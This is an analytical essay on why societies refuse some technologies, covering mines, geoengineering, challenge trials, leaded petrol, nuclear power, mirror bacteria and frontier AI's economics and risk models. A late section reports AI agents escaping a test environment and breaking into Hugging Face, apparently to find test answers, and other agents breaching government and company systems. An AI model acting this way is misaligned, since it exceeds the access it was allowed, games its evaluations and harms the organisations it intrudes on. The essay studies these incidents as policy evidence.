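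Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led its neighbours to reconsider the treaty. Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine announced it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not allow a state to leave during a war.

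Mines were no better a weapon in 2025 than in 1997, but the chance of needing them had risen. The Baltic states had been members of the mine-ban treaty for about twenty years or more, long enough to count as a lasting refusal by the definition used here, and they left within months of deciding that their security required it. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, against Finland's 1,300 or more, and it hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty, so it had less to gain from mines and more reputation to lose. The condition that refusing gives up only a small benefit still holds for most members, but not for the five that left.

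### Solar geoengineering

The other two cases look like counterexamples, because people passed up benefits in the trillions of dollars. One is solar geoengineering, which no country has tried. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and the most common proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), it would have direct costs of $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests, would probably add $100 billion a year or less.

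AI Impacts also estimated what particular actors could gain, and the figures are much smaller.

| Actor | What it could gain | What weakens the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| A broad group of countries | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | The countries would have to agree on how much to cool the planet |
| One large country | About $10 billion a year more than its present climate policies bring | Unmeasured risks, and no outdoor experiments to measure them |
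| A coastal city | Avoided flood losses, in some cases larger than the cost of cooling the whole planet | Levees cost about the same or less |
| A large oil company | Protection of its market, from annual profits of $10–25 billion | A backlash could close important markets to it |

For the United States, $10 billion is about 0.03% of national output, a loss too small for anyone to notice. The estimate is probably low for a hot, populous country such as India, because it relies on what governments already spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. But by these figures, no single actor with the means turned down anything close to a trillion dollars.

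Private companies are now trying to profit from cooling the climate. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to customers. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but after the company launched balloons in Mexico, the government there announced a ban in January 2023. Stardust Solutions, founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop particles and equipment that it hopes to sell to governments. If a government bought them, the benefit would still be spread across the public, but the supplier would also profit and would lobby to renew its contract.

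Opposition has grown too. Harvard University ended its planned stratospheric experiment in 2024 without a flight. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 outlawed releasing substances into the air to alter the weather or sunlight. By contrast, Britain's research agency ARIA funded a programme in 2025 that includes small outdoor tests. As warming continues, each country will have more to gain from using the technology, so refusing it will become harder.

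### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which lets them test a vaccine in weeks with few people instead of waiting for thousands to be exposed by chance. AI Impacts counts at least 60 such trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, across 25 pathogens, compared with about 6,000 trials of all kinds for COVID-19 alone. Researchers ran no challenge trials for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts thinks that challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, and in its table of resisted technologies it estimates the loss at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

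The estimate assumes that waiting for trial results was what held up vaccination. But factories could not make doses fast enough in early 2021, so earlier approval might have saved less time than it appears to. This makes the lower end of the range more plausible, though that is still an enormous loss.

Vaccine makers would have received little of the benefit of earlier approval. Demand was not going to disappear in a month or two, so Pfizer or Moderna would have sold about the same number of doses slightly sooner. A company that infected volunteers against the rules would have lost its standing among doctors, and AI Impacts suspects the company might not have survived.

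Ethics committees and regulators, which decide whether a trial may go ahead, had even less to gain. The public blames them if they approve a trial and a volunteer dies, but almost nobody does if they refuse and thousands of strangers die waiting for a vaccine. In the inequality, their b is close to zero and their d is large, so they refuse even when society would gain from going ahead. AI Impacts is unsure whether anybody designed this asymmetry or whether it is a by-product of politics, where people gain more from placing blame than from giving credit.

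### Whether these two cases refute the condition

AI Impacts cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it is unclear who could have captured the value.

The condition becomes circular if we treat the fact that a technology wasn't built as proof that nobody could have captured its value, because then no case could count against the condition. We need to estimate that value from other evidence. For geoengineering, AI Impacts estimated it from levee costs, oil profits and climate budgets, and the condition still holds.

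Challenge trials are a harder case because, although companies had little to gain from them, governments had a great deal. Governments were spending trillions of dollars on relief, losing tax revenue and facing angry voters, and shortening the pandemic by a month would have been worth far more to any large government than the cost of the trials. They still left the decision to bodies that would share none of the gain. So a refusal can last despite a large capturable benefit if others make the decision and the people who would profit accept it. It is uncertain whether anyone could arrange this for AI. At present, developers decide whether to train the next model, and they keep the revenue.

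### What AI developers earn and expect to earn

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from unnamed people who have seen its accounts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion (unaudited) | $10 billion (one unnamed person) |
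| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion (unaudited) | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion at the end of October (company filing) | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed people) |
| Computing commitments | About $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure | About $750 billion by 2030 |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

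The Anthropic figures come from its filings, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The third-quarter results are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly revenue is from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's operating loss is from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which repeats a report by The Information.

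OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely moved in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has confirmed on the record only that it was close to $50 billion at the end of September. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, and still expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027.

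Neither company made an operating profit in the third quarter, although Anthropic had made $974 million in the second. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half is an accounting charge, which arose because notes that convert into its shares became more valuable. By refusing, the developers would mainly give up future profit, and investors have put a price on that. If investors want a 5% yearly return, the two valuations together imply expected profits of the order of $140 billion a year. This crude estimate is more than ten times what AI Impacts thinks a large country would gain from geoengineering.

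Anthropic then sold shares to the public, raising about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately, for a total of about $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The $81.3 billion in the headlines leaves out the extra shares and the private sale. Several of the seven companies control parts of the chip supply chain that have few alternatives, so the companies best placed to withhold chips from AI developers now hold shares that would lose value if they did.

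Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to build. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its computing commitments probably put more pressure on it to build, because it has promised suppliers $895 billion and needs rapidly growing revenue to pay them, whatever its founders prefer.

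Some investors think the expectations are too high. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, but the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October amid talk of an AI bubble, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A crash would reduce the benefit given up by refusing AI, much as the oil shock did for supersonic airliners. It would also leave the suppliers with half-built data centres and a strong interest in filling them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware.

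AI developers offer to give up little on their own, which suggests they think they would lose a lot by doing so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the prospectus as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones. By his account, the company claims it will lose to its rivals without this and will slow down only if the whole industry does. Even during the training delay it announced days after the share sale, Anthropic kept smaller-scale research going, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei wants Congress to bind everyone. OpenAI's leaders say they would rather do without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) than lose control of it, but nothing has yet required them to act on this conditional refusal.

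### Medicine, science and measured productivity

Hopes for AI go far beyond software sales. In a 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five to ten. Patients would receive most of the benefit, as they would have with faster vaccines, while an AI company would receive fees from the laboratories. The medical benefits alone therefore give a developer less reason to build AI than they give society. Governments have more reason than developers, because they pay for health care and answer to voters who are ill.

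The measured gains from AI are much smaller than the promised ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time with AI chatbots, and the effect on their earnings and recorded hours was close to zero. In a randomised trial in 2025, the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

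Both studies predate the coding agents behind Anthropic's recent growth, so they probably understate what the tools can do now. In later work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Customers' spending is evidence to the contrary. Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in September, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express. But firms may be buying because they fear falling behind. A Capgemini survey cited by Khaleej Times also found that 59% of executives at large companies plan to use open-weight models more as AI costs exceed their budgets. That shift would reduce the developers' share of the benefit, but not the benefit itself.

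The productivity evidence matters less to this condition than it seems to, because actors decide based on the benefits they expect, and the American and Chinese governments expect large ones. A few studies with mixed results have not changed their expectations, though ten more years of disappointing statistics might.

### Military value

Military customers account for little of the developers' revenue. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small amount compared with Anthropic's quarterly sales. Military AI is expected to be valuable instead for intelligence analysis, weapons, cyberattack and faster military research, and above all for keeping a rival from being the only one with these capabilities. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called global technological dominance a national security imperative.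 China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

This benefit led countries on Russia's borders to abandon the mine ban. Finland could do without mines until it thought a war was possible, and a government that fears war in the next decade will find it hard to do without a general-purpose military technology that its rival is building. Frontier AI is harder to refuse than mines because mines matter on one kind of battlefield, while nobody knows the limits of what AI might do. A government that does not know how useful a weapon will be may overestimate it, as many did with poison gas, but it cannot find this out from a rival's promise to abstain.

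### Formal models of the trade-off

Economists and philosophers have asked how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. Their models describe a single decision-maker acting for everyone, so they leave out how much of the benefit any one actor would capture. They show how large the forgone benefit would be for an actor that counted all of it.

The best-known economic model is by Charles Jones of Stanford University. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance δ of human extinction each year. Running it for a little longer adds g to consumption and puts everybody's life at risk with probability δ. The planner should therefore stop when

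v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because more money does less for them while life is still worth as much or more.

In Jones's main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the existential risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is currently worth about six years of consumption. The planner stops using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

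- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three.
- If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, the planner stops after four and a half years. Consumption has risen by 57%, and the accumulated risk is about 4%.
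- If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, and the planner never starts.

Doubling one disputed parameter therefore turns a reckless policy into a cautious one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the yearly risk grows with consumption. With risk aversion above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast growth becomes. Humanity's expected survival time in that model is √(π/(2εg)), where g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly the risk responds to consumption. Quadrupling the growth rate thus halves the expected survival time.

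The result changes if AI also saves lives. Jones finds that planners accept much more risk for longer lives than for higher consumption, because they are then trading lives for lives, and because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Much of the disagreement about how much refusal gives up is therefore about whether AI would greatly extend life, and how soon.

The planner could also spend on safety. In one of the papers he lists behind his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones concluded that spending more than 1% of national income a year to reduce the existential risk from AI would be justified over a wide range of assumptions, even counting only people alive now. Tom Houlden extended Jones's first model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, to let pauses make AI safer. His original calculations contained an error. With the corrected code, a pause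 was the best choice in some cases.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, reaches the most permissive conclusion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when

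(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time, so waiting makes a launch safer, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In a simplified version, which ignores the small value of the years spent waiting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to m/(m + r), where m is the yearly death rate without AI and r is the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. With m at 2.5% and an initial risk of 50%, the results are as follows.

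| Yearly reduction in risk (r) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | Just under 5 years |
| 10% | 20% | About 9 years |
| 1% | 71% | None, because the risk is already lower |

Slow progress on safety favours an early launch because waiting then achieves almost nothing. In Bostrom's fuller tables, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. A 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay because it gives less weight to life centuries from now. For many settings, he recommends developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

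The 97% figure marks only the point where average life expectancy stops rising. A gamble near that threshold would kill almost everyone for a small chance of very long lives. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each additional year, which makes such bets less appealing. The figure also leaves out future generations, which is a larger problem. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom acknowledges leaving out the aim of minimising existential risk, and says other factors would matter in choosing the best timeline overall. If people who might live later count at all, extinction is far worse and a long delay matters relatively little. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper abhorrent under present circumstances.

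Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a pause of a few years can be worthwhile, while a permanent refusal almost never is. A state or company that pauses loses only the benefits it would have had during the delay, provided that it trusts its rivals to pause too. If it does not trust them, it expects to lose the lead, and pausing gives up almost as much as refusing permanently.

Frontier AI does not meet the condition that refusers give up little. The leading developers expect to lose their place in the industry if they abstain, and the American and Chinese governments expect to lose security as well. A short pause that bound all of them would come closer to partly meeting this condition, since each would keep its present products and relative position.

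## Whether the harm can be seen and traced to its source

Developers may leave a very profitable technology alone if they expect to pay for the damage it does. When people can see the harm, voters and customers demand a ban, and governments become willing to impose larger penalties. If investigators can trace the harm, courts and governments can charge the damage to whoever caused it. Harm can be visible without being traceable, as in a smoky city where everyone can see the smoke but no resident can show which chimney made her ill. It can also be traceable but go unnoticed by the public, as often happens when investigators trace a stolen database to one careless company.

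### From damage to liability

Suppose a technology does damage H to other people, and courts and regulators make the builder pay a share a of it. The builder then adds only aH to d, the harm it expects to suffer itself. Leaving d aside, if H is 20 and the builder stands to gain 10, a builder who expects to pay for a tenth of the damage expects to lose 2 and goes ahead, while one who expects to pay for 60% expects to lose 12 and stops.

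The share is smallest when the harm is a slight rise in a common illness. American courts usually ask whether the defendant's product more likely than not caused the claimant's illness. If exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by R, the fraction of exposed patients who owe their illness to the exposure is roughly

(R − 1)/R

Heavy smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, so about 95% of lung cancers among heavy smokers can be attributed to smoking. For an exposure that raises a risk by 20%, the share is about 17%. No single patient could win a lawsuit on that evidence, even if the exposure had killed thousands, because the risk has to more than double before the exposure is the probable cause of any one case. This calculation leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner because of the exposure, so it can understate the harm.

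Governments can sue on behalf of a whole population when individual injuries can't be traced to a particular company. Several Californian cities and counties sued lead paint makers for public nuisance, a claim about a danger to the community. In 2019 three companies settled for $305 million, although nobody had shown whose paint had poisoned which child.

### Leaded petrol

Engineers at General Motors found in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The next year, dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital and five died after convulsions, according to *World eliminates leaded petrol in ‘huge milestone’ for health, environment* (2021). Staff had nicknamed the place the "looney gas building". Several American cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its makers withdrew it while the government investigated.

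Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned in 1925 that lead from exhausts would poison city dwellers so gradually that leaded fuel would be in use everywhere before anyone noticed. A government committee examined about 250 garage workers and drivers over some months, found no grounds for a ban, and asked for further studies. Sales resumed in 1926. The harm to refinery workers was sudden and easy to trace to particular buildings, so the companies made those buildings safer. Nobody could yet see the harm to the public, and leaded fuel stayed on the market.

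The lead industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the blood was natural and did no harm below a threshold. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contamination everywhere while measuring the age of the Earth, argued that modern people carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman compared lead levels in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren. The children with the most lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least.

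American health surveys largely answered the objection that the children might have got their lead from paint or food. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by about half, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline in petrol lead. Lead use had begun to fall partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers began fitting in 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency then cut the permitted lead content of petrol by about 90% between mid-1985 and the start of 1986.

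The rest of the world took longer. The United States, China and India had stopped using leaded petrol by 2002 (Kannampilly 2021, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*), but 117 countries still used it that year, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP helped 86 of them switch, partly by testing people's blood and publishing the results. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, used up its supply in July 2021. UNEP estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The estimate comes from models because death certificates don't record leaded petrol as a cause. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

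The harm from leaded petrol could not be seen and traced to its source in 1925, but it could be by about 1980. Tracing this diffuse harm took roughly half a century when the sellers funded the science.

### Nuclear power

Reactor accidents are far easier to see. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, releasing little radiation and causing no clear health effects. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about thirty people within months. In 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, while the evacuation led to more than 2,000 deaths.

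Voters and governments responded to each accident. Swedes voted in 1980, the year after Three Mile Island, to phase out nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all its reactors by 1990. After Fukushima, Germany shut eight reactors within months and closed its last three in April 2023.

Investigators can trace a radiation release to one plant. Detectors in Sweden picked up Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Tracing a cancer to the release is much harder. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that radiation would eventually kill about 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people, in addition to roughly 100,000 who would die of cancer anyway. The chance that Chernobyl caused any one cancer death in this group is therefore about 4%. Thyroid cancer in children is an exception, because it is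 normally so rare that most cases near the plant clearly came from the accident. Liability treaties make a plant's operator pay whether or not it was at fault. Fukushima's owner has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation.

Public fear of nuclear power is out of proportion to the deaths it has caused. Hannah Ritchie's count for Our World in Data puts nuclear power at about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and coal at about 25. Using the estimate of 4,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl would still leave nuclear power below 0.1. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987 that American students and members of the League of Women Voters had ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts had ranked it twentieth. He argued that people respond to an accident as a signal of what might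 follow, so an accident that kills nobody can still end an industry's growth. Coal kills more people every year, but mostly through air pollution, so people have no particular date or place to remember.

People also die because of the mismatch. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost power.

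It is less clear that the accidents caused the refusals. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, and according to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition began to affect costs around 1970, nine years before Three Mile Island. Germany first legislated for a phase-out in 2002, sixteen years after the last major accident. France kept building reactors after Chernobyl. Accidents seem to have tipped the decision in countries that already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and to have changed little elsewhere.

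Several governments have since changed course. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025. That month President Trump signed orders meant to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, and in June the World Bank ended its long-standing refusal to finance reactors. In January 2026 Fukushima's owner restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first it had brought back since the disaster. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is due to reopen to supply Microsoft, which needs electricity for its data centres. Climate targets, rising demand for power and high gas prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had all made nuclear power harder to refuse. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025.

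Harm from nuclear power is as easy to see and trace to its source as harm from any technology. Italy has refused nuclear power for more than 35 years, but elsewhere the memory of an accident has mattered less as countries gave up more by going without it.

### Mirror bacteria

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so none has caused any harm. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

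In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and enzymes cut up proteins only if the handedness fits, so mirror bacteria might escape much of the immune response in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could not use most ordinary nutrients, which would limit their growth, but some nutrients have no handedness, and engineers could give the bacteria the means to use more. A strain that escaped from a laboratory might then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species, with no obvious way to remove it.

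"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" said that making a mirror-image organism was probably at least a decade away. It asked laboratories not to try, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong new evidence showed that the organism would be safe. It did not object to mirror-image molecules, which are useful in drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The call was unusual because some of the people who made it had worked towards mirror life themselves and gave up the goal. Scientists have since held meetings on the subject, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The main disagreement is about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells, would help make long mirror-image drugs cheaply, but it would also be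 a large step towards a mirror cell. Some researchers want restraint to begin there, and others think that would give up useful medicine for a distant risk.

Mirror bacteria narrowly meet this condition. Most experts who have examined the argument agree about what the harm would be. Since no such organism occurs in nature, finding one would prove that somebody had made it, and few laboratories could have done so. It is too early to call the refusal lasting, and it has required little sacrifice so far, since there is no market for mirror bacteria. But the case does show that scientists can act on a forecast of harm if they find it convincing.

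### AI systems that broke into other people's computers

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, and that they reached no customer content except five datasets.

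Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) named its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had overlooked earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

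Other cases took longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into Australian government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

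| Intrusion | When it happened | When the developer named itself | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 9–13 July | 21 July | 8 to 12 days |
| Australian government websites, by an OpenAI agent | June | September | About three months |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | Up to nearly four months |

In each case the public learned who was responsible because the developer said so. OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian government in September through a low-level public email inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. A developer can trace an attack this way only when the agents run on its own computers, where it keeps records. If a criminal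 ran an open-weight model on rented machines, no developer would have records of the attack.

Legal action followed, although no court has yet ruled on who is liable. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). News came a day later that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). A coalition of 15 states has demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

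California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, the claim that had worked against the lead-paint makers. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but made only 27 public. It wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it surrender profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

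The fixed penalties could be tiny for OpenAI. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about five minutes at its third-quarter rate. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of users misled, and having to surrender profits or comply with a strict injunction would cost far more. The state has much to lose from a weaker industry. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state sued anyway, which is some evidence that a traceable harm can outweigh an economic interest.

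Australia's experience shows that tracing a harm to its source is not enough if the law holds nobody responsible for it. Everyone agreed that an OpenAI agent had entered the portal, but it had broken no current law, and the police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Criminal offences usually require a person who intended the act or was reckless about it. A government review recommended an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, which would make the company liable without proof that anyone had ordered the act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he plans to introduce legislation in 2027 with compulsory reporting and a regulator able to impose large penalties. OpenAI had found no evidence that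 its agent reached patient records, and Albanese called the breach minor.

For this kind of harm, frontier AI partly meets the condition. So far, investigators can trace only minor intrusions to a developer, and mostly with the developer's help.

### Jobs, persuasion and gradual loss of influence

Other harms are more like those of leaded exhaust than a reactor accident, because they are spread out and hard to trace. The best-known evidence on jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers. In 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held up. Their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19% but finds no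 widespread displacement of workers.

Other researchers find little or no effect, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. These results can all be true, because job losses confined to young people in a few occupations would hardly show in a national average.

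The harder dispute is over the cause. The decline among young workers began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but also when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The Stanford group compared workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that hit all of a firm's employees equally but not those that fall hardest on junior programmers. A rejected applicant cannot know whether AI was the reason and has nobody to sue.

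Researchers can measure AI's persuasive effect in an experiment, but it is almost impossible to trace outside one. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The conversations shifted opinions, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers could measure these effects because they randomly assigned participants to models. After a close election, nobody could rerun the campaign without AI to see which votes AI had changed.

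Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a still more diffuse harm in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supplied these instead, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no system disobeyed an order. Each step would look like an ordinary efficiency gain. Sceptics reply that voters would notice and could tax or regulate the companies, which is plausible while voters still have that power. If the argument is right, no single developer would have caused the loss of influence, so there would be nobody to hold liable.

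None of these diffuse harms meets the condition. The evidence on jobs is the most likely to improve, because payroll records arrive monthly and economists are already studying them. A persistent gap could make AI's harm to jobs visible and traceable, as the blood surveys did for the harm from lead, though probably not quickly.

### Catastrophe that has not happened

People who want frontier AI stopped mostly fear harms that have not occurred, such as humans permanently losing control of AI systems or a pandemic created with AI's help. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. Answers that vary this much with wording are not firm forecasts, and a large group of respondents thought the risk was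 very small.

Biologists also relied on a forecast, but they could check many of its steps separately. Laboratories can already test whether enzymes cut mirror proteins and whether immune cells react to them. The argument about AI depends on the behavior of systems that do not exist yet. Experiments on present models help only if later models resemble them, which is one of the main points in dispute.

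Some forecasts are closer to being testable. In September 2026 Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons his position had hardened. According to The Indian Express, he warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By late 2027 people will be able to see whether he was right about the timing.

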